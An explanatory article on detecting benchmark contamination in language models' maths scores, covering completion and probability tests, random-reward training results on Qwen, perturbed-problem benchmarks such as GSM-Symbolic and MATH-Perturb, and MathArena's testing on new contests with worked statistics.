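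CoDeC scores for heavily contaminated datasets are usually close to 100%. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for example when their items are so varied that seeing one doesn't help with the next. Zawalski and colleagues therefore treat a score above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. They tested more than 40 recent models and found that most scored well below 80%, but a few came close to it or scored very differently from other models on particular benchmarks.

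The 99.9% figure comes from fairly easy cases. The datasets the models had seen were parts of their main training corpora, such as a large collection of scientific papers, whereas a leaked benchmark may be a tiny fraction of the data. A high CoDeC score can result from test-specific practice as well as from contamination. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, CoDeC gave a high score for MMLU questions the model had never seen.

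Min-K% and CoDeC both require the probabilities that a model assigns to text the tester supplies. Companies with closed models rarely reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can use the two tests mainly on open models.

### Cutting off the reasoning

Completion and probability tests check for exact wording, so they can miss a model that trained on paraphrases. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of problems from MATH and let it try 16 times. It reached the right answer for 38.6% of problems in their original wording and 19.1% of paraphrased problems.

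Their alternative, the Zero-CoT Probe, keeps the model from writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. With an open model, the tester begins the model's reply with words that introduce the final answer, so the model must give the answer immediately. With a closed model, the tester asks for the answer alone. A model that has trained on a problem, in any wording, may have learned to link the question directly to the answer. If so, it will be right more often than it could be by calculating without written steps.

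Lan and colleagues estimate that ability by writing a control version of each problem. They paraphrase the text and change the numbers while keeping them about the same size. For example, a question about a 12-inch stack of books with 80 pages to the inch gets new measurements and a new answer. If a model answers without reasoning and does equally well on both sets, it is probably good at mental arithmetic, but if it does clearly better on the original set, it probably remembers the answers. The researchers found that the gap between contaminated and clean problems widened as they removed more of the reasoning, since a model that can reason may solve both kinds. They report that contamination is widespread among prominent open and closed models.

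The comparison is reliable only if the control problems are as hard as the originals. People who write test problems often choose numbers that work out neatly, so new numbers may make the mental arithmetic harder even if the steps are the same. In its current form, the method also works only on problems with numbers that can be changed. Asking a closed reasoning model for the answer alone restricts only its visible reply, so it can still reason in a hidden chain of thought first.

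### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

A strange result from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made it important for researchers using Qwen to know what the model had memorized. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but replaced the usual check for a correct answer with other rules. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

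| The model earned a reward when | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched its own most common answer from before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, mostly stayed level or got worse under random and wrong rewards. The effect also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, reward rules other than correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

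Much of the MATH-500 gain came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6% when each problem is wrapped in Qwen's chat template, the standard markup for a conversation, and 72.2% when it gets the problem alone. Training with random rewards took the model from 49.4% to 70.8%, so it did little more than raise it to a level it could already reach without the template. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that a prompt with irrelevant placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results, and argued that the papers had understated the models' starting scores.

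Shao and colleagues suggest that a coin toss can move the model towards better answers because of clipping, a limit on how far one round of training may change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so it never restricts the token's rise. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, but clipping favours tokens that were already very likely, so the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

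Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism and argue that the model drifts towards remembered answers. Llama gains nothing because it remembers little of MATH-500. To test this, they built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates at random, so none of them can be in Qwen's training data. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

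45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

A model almost never gets every decimal right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + 10⁻⁶), 1).

An answer of 8586 to the problem above would receive a reward of 0.9998. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, first with five-step problems and then with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers rewarded inaccurate answers, performance collapsed.

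Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. RandomCalculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its problems are a different kind from those in MATH-500 as well as being new. They test long decimal arithmetic, where choosing a good method matters less than in a competition problem. AIME 2025 is more like MATH-500, and the gains from false rewards were small there too, but it has only 30 problems and this model fails most of them, so it can't settle the question.

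Shao and colleagues think the model improves because it starts to write code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Rewarding wrong answers may also help because many of them come from mostly sound reasoning, and because the model earns a reward only if it states an answer that the checker can read.

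The researchers tested the habit directly by making each model begin its solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%, which would explain why Llama did not benefit. But the habit explains only part of Qwen's gains. When the researchers withheld rewards from solutions with Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping Qwen, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

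Other researchers dispute both accounts. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the effect of clipping is at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping in their runs, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen scores without clipping go up or down by chance. Chen and colleagues also obtained gains from random rewards on a Llama model trained on R1's output. They argue that strong models benefit because most of their attempts are already correct. But they note that this Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement does not rule out memory. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is probably contaminated too, did not gain in their runs, which is better evidence that memory alone is not enough to produce the gains.

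*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with no problems in the training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens, and rewarded it at random. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same training without the instruction did not produce a comparable gain. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Training can evidently bring out a general habit of answering maths questions, even in models outside the Qwen family. However, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5's internal workings and argues that false rewards make it switch to retrieving stored answers.

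*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memory and habit could both contribute. Either way, Qwen learned no new mathematics from the coin toss, so a 21-point rise on an old benchmark is not enough to show that a training method works.

### Remembering a problem and solving it

A model may remember a problem's wording without knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems exactly when given the first 80% of each, but it solved only 4 when given the full text. Even if it guessed some endings because they were stock phrases, it remembered far more problems than it could solve.

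The four correct answers may have come from memory. In the extended results, Wu and colleagues report that the model also gave four correct answers when it saw only 40% of each problem. On AIME 2025, it solved five problems when it saw the full text and none when it saw 40%.

On MATH-500, memory cannot easily account for the whole score. If the model answered from memory all of the 54.6% of problems whose text it could complete, it must also have answered 39% of the others correctly to score 72.2%, since (0.722 − 0.546)/(1 − 0.546) = 0.39. It may have remembered some of those too, and it may have been able to solve many of the problems it remembered. A completion test therefore helps identify which scores to distrust, but it does not show what the model would have scored on problems it had not seen.

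### Why the signal fades in reasoning models

A negative result is even harder to interpret, particularly for reasoning models. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tried to detect the contamination, with the other half as unseen questions for comparison.

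Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged about 27% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised its score by 11.3 points to 38.4%, and adding the benchmark questions raised it by another 8.8 points to 47.2%. More than half of the improvement came from the clean examples. Using the benchmark questions only in a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference.

Right after the contaminated fine-tuning, detection worked moderately well. Min-K% and two similar tests had an AUROC of about 73%. LiRA, which assumes that the tester has access to data like the model's training data, reached 89%. Wang and colleagues then gave the model reinforcement learning on clean problems, and AUROC fell across the ten detection methods they tried. It was still falling at the end of their longest run, which lasted 156 steps. Developers train for much longer, which the researchers expect would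 bring all existing methods close to 50%.

The tests rely on a model being more confident on problems it has trained on than on similar ones it has not. Reinforcement learning makes the model more confident on both, and the difference shrinks. Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean examples did not have the same effect. They trace the shrinkage to the way many reinforcement learning methods weight and clip their updates.

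The contaminated model kept most of its advantage after the evidence of contamination had faded. After clean reinforcement learning, it averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data. Its lead had narrowed from 8.8 points to 5.0.

Detection was no better when the researchers fine-tuned advanced reasoning models on benchmark questions as the last step of training, even though no reinforcement learning followed. Almost every method performed close to chance. The models had become more confident about unseen questions from the same benchmarks, as well as the ones they had trained on. Similarly, fine-tuning on half of the MuSR mysteries raised the score on both halves.

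Later training can also hide what a model has seen. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and tested whether they could complete the rest. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems and 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The finished model, which Alibaba made by training the base version further, had seen the same pretraining data but completed only 7.4% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2024. It may have forgotten the wording, or it may have learned to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. A completion test cannot distinguish the two.

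R1's training also ended with reinforcement learning, so a completion or probability test that showed no sign of memorization would be weak evidence that its fine-tuning data contained no benchmark problems.

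## Changing known problems and measuring the drop

Testers can also change a benchmark problem and compare a model's scores on the two versions. This requires only the model's answers, so it works on closed models. A lower score on the changed version may mean that the model relied on something particular to the original, or that the new version is harder.

### Four ways to change a problem

The mildest change keeps the problem's structure and replaces names, numbers or variable letters. A model that remembers only the original answer will fail, but having practised the method is still enough to succeed. A stronger change alters a condition so that the usual method no longer works, which tests whether the model checks that a method applies before using it. Testers can also add an irrelevant fact to see whether the model ignores it. Or they can have a program generate new problems, as with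 RandomCalculation, but then there is usually no original to compare them with.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, give the first and last problems below. The middle one is an invented illustration.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ten people sit at a round table, and three random ones will give a talk. How likely is it that the three occupy neighbouring seats? | 10/120 = 1/12 |
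| New numbers | The same question with twelve people | 12/220 = 3/55 |
| Familiar method fails | The three speak in a set order. How likely is it that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third? | 20/720 = 1/36 |

The familiar method counts groups of three and ignores their order. In the last version order matters, because the second speaker has to sit in the middle. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In 3 of the 10 failures, it reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

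### School problems with new numbers

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They also made versions of the questions with an irrelevant fact added, and tested 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
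|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers made little difference to the strongest models' scores, but adding the irrelevant facts lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data.

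Critics found that harder arithmetic could explain part of the drop in scores when a problem's numbers are changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined a template based on a question about 62 toys in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. The template picked a total between 100 and 500, so it could never reproduce the original question. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the question's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark, although one template may not represent the other 99.

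Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. They found a significant change in only 8. The new versions of the questions contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the significance in 4 of the 8. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. All the models they tested have under 30 billion parameters and predate the current generation. The other 12 models may still have had a small drop, because 100 original questions are too few to rule one out.

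Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results lose significance under the critics' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions. They also argue that the models they checked calculate reliably with numbers of this size.

### Whether the irrelevant facts were irrelevant

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-fact test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions for that test, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting facts for 945 questions. Scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the facts as truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

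The drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which was the same version that Apple tested, so the improvement came from removing questions rather than from better models. According to the post, it is reasonable for a model to use a fact that the questioner chose to mention.

That defence works better for some questions than others. One of Apple's problems asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could fairly wonder whether to count the donated ones. The kiwi problem is clearer, because small kiwis still count towards the total. The filter may also have removed good test questions. It rejected a remark that bags "used to contain" a different weight last season, which a careful reader might well ignore. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the facts, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the two often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant.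 A filter that relies on language models could discard the facts that mislead them. The rerun shows that the 2024 figures probably overstated the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the problem never existed.

### Competition problems

GSM8K is too easy to reveal much about reasoning models. For MATH-Perturb, twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the benchmark that MATH-500 is drawn from. For each problem, they wrote one version that the original method still solves and one that needs a different method, changing the wording as little as possible. A second annotator checked every answer. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

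| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, depended on the particular problems it was trained on. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. When only inessential details changed, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly on the test problems, from 5.2% to 7.8%. o1-mini's score changed by less than 3 points on either set, so simple recall of answers cannot explain its score on the originals.

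o1-mini did lose 16 points when the old method failed. These versions are harder by design, though, as the annotators deliberately chose changes that called for more advanced skills, such as raising the degree of a polynomial. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers and attributed 40% to memorised methods or assumptions. There were 56 problems where o1-mini solved an easier version and failed the hard one. If 40% held for all of them, memorised methods would account for about 22 failures, or 8 points of accuracy. With a sample of 20, however, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths.

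*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates and uses programs to produce new versions of 100 of them. For 37 problems, the programs change both the numbers and the variable letters. In a problem about a spiral on a grid, for example, the grid size changes from 2011 to 4680. For the other 63, the programs change only the letters and wording, so harder arithmetic cannot explain a failure.

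OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the full set and did significantly worse on the new versions than on their originals. The size of its drop is unclear, because the paper gives 19.6 percentage points in its summary and 17% in its results. The results also include drops of 36% for GPT-4o and 37.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. Since most of the changes were superficial, these drops are better evidence of memorization than the GSM-Symbolic scores are.

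The researchers also contaminated a model on purpose by fine-tuning it on the original problems. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on those problems and from 12% to 33% on the new versions. The widening gap between the two scores confirms that the method can detect contamination. But training on the originals also added 21 points on the new versions, so a score on altered problems may still include some benefit from contamination.

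### Separating difficulty from familiarity

Hong, Wu and colleagues tested R1 itself in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. They wrote programs that replace the numbers in 115 MATH problems and generated five new versions of each. R1 solved all the originals and 92.5% of the new versions. OpenAI's o3-mini's score fell from 97.4% to 92.5%.

These drops are hard to interpret because random numbers can make a problem's arithmetic harder. In one original problem, a right triangle has short sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26. A new version has short sides of 6 and 21, so the longest side is √477 and the answer needs rounding. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and found no significant rise in calculation errors, but the new problems may still differ from the originals in other ways.

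R1's errors were also concentrated. About two-thirds came from 7 of the 115 problems, for which it solved the original but at most one of the five new versions. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had 7 such problems, and none of the 33 models had fewer than 5. Such similar counts across such different models are a reason to check the programs. If every model failed on the same problems, a faulty answer key or an unclear question would be a more likely cause than memorization.

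Hong and colleagues also adapted 115 programming exercises into mathematics questions, which they considered unlikely to be in any training data in that form. When they changed the numbers, R1's score fell from 80.0% to 72.2%, about as much as on MATH. If the adapted questions were new to R1, training on them can't explain this drop, and whatever does explain it may also explain much of the drop on MATH.

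A tester can build this comparison into the experiment from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 200 public problems and 200 newly written, unpublished ones. The tester alters both sets in the same way, and the model attempts the altered versions too.

| Invented results | Public problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both versions | 130 | 125 |
| Solved only the original | 40 | 25 |
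| Solved only the altered version | 10 | 15 |
| Solved neither | 20 | 35 |
| Score on originals | 85% | 75% |
| Score on altered versions | 70% | 70% |

The score falls by 15 points on the public problems and by 5 on the new ones. The model has never seen the new problems, so their 5-point fall measures only the added difficulty. If the changes add equal difficulty to both sets, then

lost familiarity = 15 − 5 = 10 points.

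Comparing results problem by problem also reduces the noise. If the model solves only the original for b problems and only the altered version for c problems, out of n pairs, the standard error of the drop is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the public problems and 3.1 for the new ones. If the tester treated the two scores as unrelated, the figure for the public problems would be 4.1. Combining the two errors gives the 10-point estimate a standard error of 4.6, so the 95% range runs from about 1 to 19 points. Even with 800 answers, the tester can conclude little more than that familiarity probably helped.

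Testing people on both versions is another control. If people who have seen neither version also lose 5 points, the altered problems are probably harder. This is less reliable than using new problems, because people and models find different things difficult. In MATH-Perturb, every model solved the hard version of at least one problem despite failing both easier versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 20 of the 279 problems.

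### Newer models and generated problems

Scores now drop less when a problem's numbers are changed. Huang and colleagues report that models lost 58% to 80% of their original score on an earlier benchmark of altered MATH problems. On MATH-Perturb, no closed model lost more than a tenth of its score when the original method still worked. There is less evidence about changes that make the original method fail. The 2026 studies of GSM-Symbolic do not test such changes, so they cannot show whether newer models avoid the 16-point drop seen in o1-mini.

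*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) avoids known problems altogether. It generates 44 kinds of task, from simple statistics to Sudoku and map-colouring puzzles, and checks the answers by calculation. Each kind has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, so even a training set with 10¹² of them would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular test problem.

| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
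|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| o3 | 97.3% | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.6% | 81.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |

Without tools such as code execution, GPT-5's overall score fell from 83.6% to 66.8%. Web search added only 0.3 points, as expected when there is no published answer to find.

These scores show that the models can solve many problems they have never seen, but the scores do not measure a drop. Srivastava and colleagues compare scores above 90% on GSM8K with scores of about 50% on generated tasks they call "equivalent". Those tasks include Sudoku, which is not equivalent to a school word problem, so the comparison cannot show how much memory contributed to the GSM8K scores.

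Generating problems does not prevent developers from training models for a specific test either. The researchers trained five models on 66,000 problems they had generated, then tested the models on new ones. Scores rose by 27 to 38 points on the easy and medium tasks and by 10 to 15 on the hard ones.

### A failure of reasoning or an ordinary mistake

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model applies an old method to a changed problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a new goal, so under their definition a model that repeats familiar steps after the goal changes is not reasoning. They add that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much in performance when only the names change. That claim needs children's scores to support it.

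Ivanova and colleagues reply that people also make mistakes when they repeat a calculation with different numbers. They see reasoning as the step from the text to the right operations, and carrying out those operations as mechanical. Długosz and colleagues also object to counting arithmetic failures as reasoning errors. This answers the criticism based on changing the numbers, but not the cases where a model chooses the wrong operations.

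One of o1-mini's errors shows how hard such cases are to classify. The original problem asks for every whole number n that satisfies

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The solution treats even and odd numbers separately and finds n = 5. The altered problem replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3 inside the brackets, which requires three cases instead of two, and asks only for the smallest solution. o1-mini worked through the new cases and found 10 and 13, then gave both as its answer. It had adapted the method correctly and answered the question from the original problem. Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation, while a teacher might call it careless reading. The model made this mistake in 5 of 20 attempts and was right in the other 15, so it was able to solve the problem but did not do so reliably.

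*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models' reliance on ordinary arithmetic more directly by changing its rules. A plus sign might mean multiplication, for instance, so that 123 + 10 = 1230. Qwen2.5-72B answered 51.3% of questions correctly when it had to work out the rule from 512 examples, and 81.7% when it was told the rule and given no examples. With few examples, models often went back to ordinary arithmetic. GPT-5 was better at working out the rules, scoring 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512.

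Qwen could therefore apply an unfamiliar rule much more often than it could discover one. That counts against the view that models can only repeat familiar steps. It also suggests that a model is most likely to fail when it isn't told that the usual method no longer applies. People may well make the same mistake, but a fair comparison would have to use people who had practised the original problems as heavily as the model had.

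## Using contest problems newer than the model

Committees write new problems for mathematics and programming contests every year, and a model cannot have trained on problems published after its release. Instead of rewriting old problems, a tester can therefore wait for the next contest and run the model on the new ones soon afterwards.

Strictly, a problem is newer than a model if it appeared after the training cut-off, the date when the model's training data ends. Outsiders usually can't verify a cut-off, so the release date is safer to use. By either date, R1 could not have trained on AIME 2025. Its base model's data ended in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the exam took place in February.

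A high score on a new contest rules out simple recall of its problems, but the model may have been trained specifically for that type of test. Contest difficulty also varies from year to year, so a model may score lower on a newer contest because the problems are harder, not because it had memorized the older ones.

### How MathArena tests models

MathArena, a project by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, has tested models on new mathematics contests since early 2025. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems. The researchers chose contests whose organisers check the problems for originality, and left out easier contests, such as Math Kangaroo, that models had already mastered.

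Four of the contests require only final answers: AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), Brown University's BRUMO and Carnegie Mellon's CMIMC. They have 130 problems in total. One HMMT problem is to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. These are 1, 21 and 81, so the answer is 103.

The researchers run the models within hours or days of a contest, using the settings each developer recommends. Every model answers each problem four times, and its score is the average. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program converts the answer to a standard form and compares it with the official one. A language model makes the same comparison separately. If the two results differ, a person reads the answer. People also check suspiciously short replies, because the company hosting the model may have cut them off.

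Small errors in the set-up can change a score as much as contamination might. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) give examples from MathArena's history in *Beyond Benchmarks*. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, they first let models run code up to 20 times per problem. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Another model did worse because the prompt told it to "think step by step", which made it stop reasoning too early.

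### Scores on the 2025 contests

In the table below, "high" and "medium" are settings for how much a model reasons before answering. OpenAI and DeepSeek released the first four models before AIME and HMMT took place in February 2025, and the other three afterwards.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | CMIMC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% | not tested | not tested |
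| o1 (medium) | 81.7% | 48.3% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 80.8% | not tested |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.7% | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| o3 (high) | 89.2% | 77.5% | 95.8% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini (high) | 91.7% | 82.5% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| R1, May 2025 update | 89.2% | 76.7% | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4% | 66.8% | not available | not available |

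The scores of o3 and o4-mini are impressive, but OpenAI released both models two months after AIME and HMMT, so outsiders can't be certain that the training data excluded those exams. This is less of a concern for o3-mini, which OpenAI released days before AIME. It scored slightly above the top 1% of human entrants on both exams. AIME entrants are strong, since students have to do well in an earlier contest to qualify.

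The jump in scores from GPT-4o to the reasoning models also appears on new problems. On AIME 2025, o1 scored 70 points higher than GPT-4o. In OpenAI's figures for AIME 2024, the first version of o1 led by 65 points. Neither model could have trained on the 2025 exam, so leaked problems cannot explain most of the jump.

### R1 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

R1 seems to have done worse on the new exam. DeepSeek reported 79.8% on AIME 2024, and MathArena measured 70.0% on AIME 2025, a fall of 9.8 points. Each exam has 30 problems, so the standard error of the difference is

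SE = √(0.798 × 0.202/30 + 0.70 × 0.30/30) = 0.111,

or about 11 points. The fall is smaller than one standard error. The 95% range runs from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 12, so the comparison on its own says very little about contamination. DeepSeek's own score for R1 on AIME 2025, which it gives in *DeepSeek-R1*, is 75%, and that would halve the fall. The company also reports 143.7 points out of 150 on the AMC 12 of November 2024, the contest that leads to AIME. That contest took place after the base model's data cut-off.

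Balunović and colleagues give R1's score on AIME 2025 as 70.0% ± 8.2. That margin would be right for 120 separate problems, but R1 answered 30 problems four times each. If each problem counts once, the margin is ±16.4. The right margin for predicting R1's score on another AIME lies between the two, because repeated attempts reduce the chance variation in R1's answers but not the variation from which problems are on the exam.

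Chance can change the score from a single attempt a lot. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs on each exam of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Its scores ranged from 57% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025. Someone who ran each exam once could have reported anything from a fall of 47 points to a rise of 3. The averages were 70.0% and 51.1%. That fall of 19 points is almost twice R1's, but by the formula above it is only about one and a half standard errors.

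### Pooling contests and models

For a 10-point drop in score between older and newer problems to equal two standard errors, a tester would need about 150 problems in each group, or five years of AIME. Testers can't get more clean problems from older exams. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), 54 of the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 overlap with the training or validation problems for one set of experiments. Nearly all of the overlap comes from DAPO, a public collection of practice problems for reinforcement learning. None of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 overlap.

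Testers can instead pool different contests from the same year. At scores around 75%, the standard error of the difference between old and new problem scores is 11 points with 30 problems on each side, and 5.4 points with 130 on each side, as in MathArena's four final-answer contests. Pooling more contests would take most of a year, and by then the tester would be comparing newer models on contests of very different difficulty.

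In MathArena, Balunović and colleagues plotted each model's AIME 2024 score against its AIME 2025 score, using human results to adjust for the change in difficulty. Suppose, hypothetically, that students at the 90th percentile solved 9 of 15 problems in 2024 and 8 in 2025. A model that solved 8 problems from 2025 should then have solved about 9 from 2024. If it solved 12, something other than difficulty probably helped.

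Most models beat this comparison's prediction for AIME 2024 by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, beat it by nearly 60%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models could complete some AIME 2024 problems from their opening words, so memorization is a plausible reason for the gap. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less famous than AIME and probably appears less often in training data.

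The fifty models' results are not independent, though, because all the models were tested on the same two exams. If AIME 2025 happened to include three problems that are unusually hard for language models but not for students, every model would lose up to 10 points, and testing more models would not reveal the cause. Such bad luck is less likely given the contrast with HMMT, and it can't easily explain why one model's result differed so much from the rest.

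Balunović and colleagues count as contamination both training on a benchmark's answers and using the benchmark to choose settings or pick the best version of a model. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the highest AIME 2024 score, part of that score is luck that will not carry over to AIME 2025. AIME 2024 scores were probably too high for many models, but the better models kept most of their score on problems they could not have seen.

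### Problems that were already online

A new contest can still contain problems similar to old ones. Within days of AIME 2025, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found that close matches to several of its problems had been online for years. Balunović and colleagues then used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that browses the web, to search for every problem, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

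The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when the first divides the second. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

In a looser match, the exam asks for the sum of all positive whole numbers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9), while a question on Mathematics Stack Exchange asks when n + 3 divides n² + 27. Both can be solved by substituting the value of n that makes the divisor zero. In the exam problem that value is −2, and the product becomes 3 × 1 × 13 = 39. So n + 2 must divide 39, which means n is 1, 11 or 37, and the answer is 49. A model that had read the web page would still have to apply the trick to a different expression, so this match is closer to ordinary practice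 than the Quora question, which is a near-duplicate.

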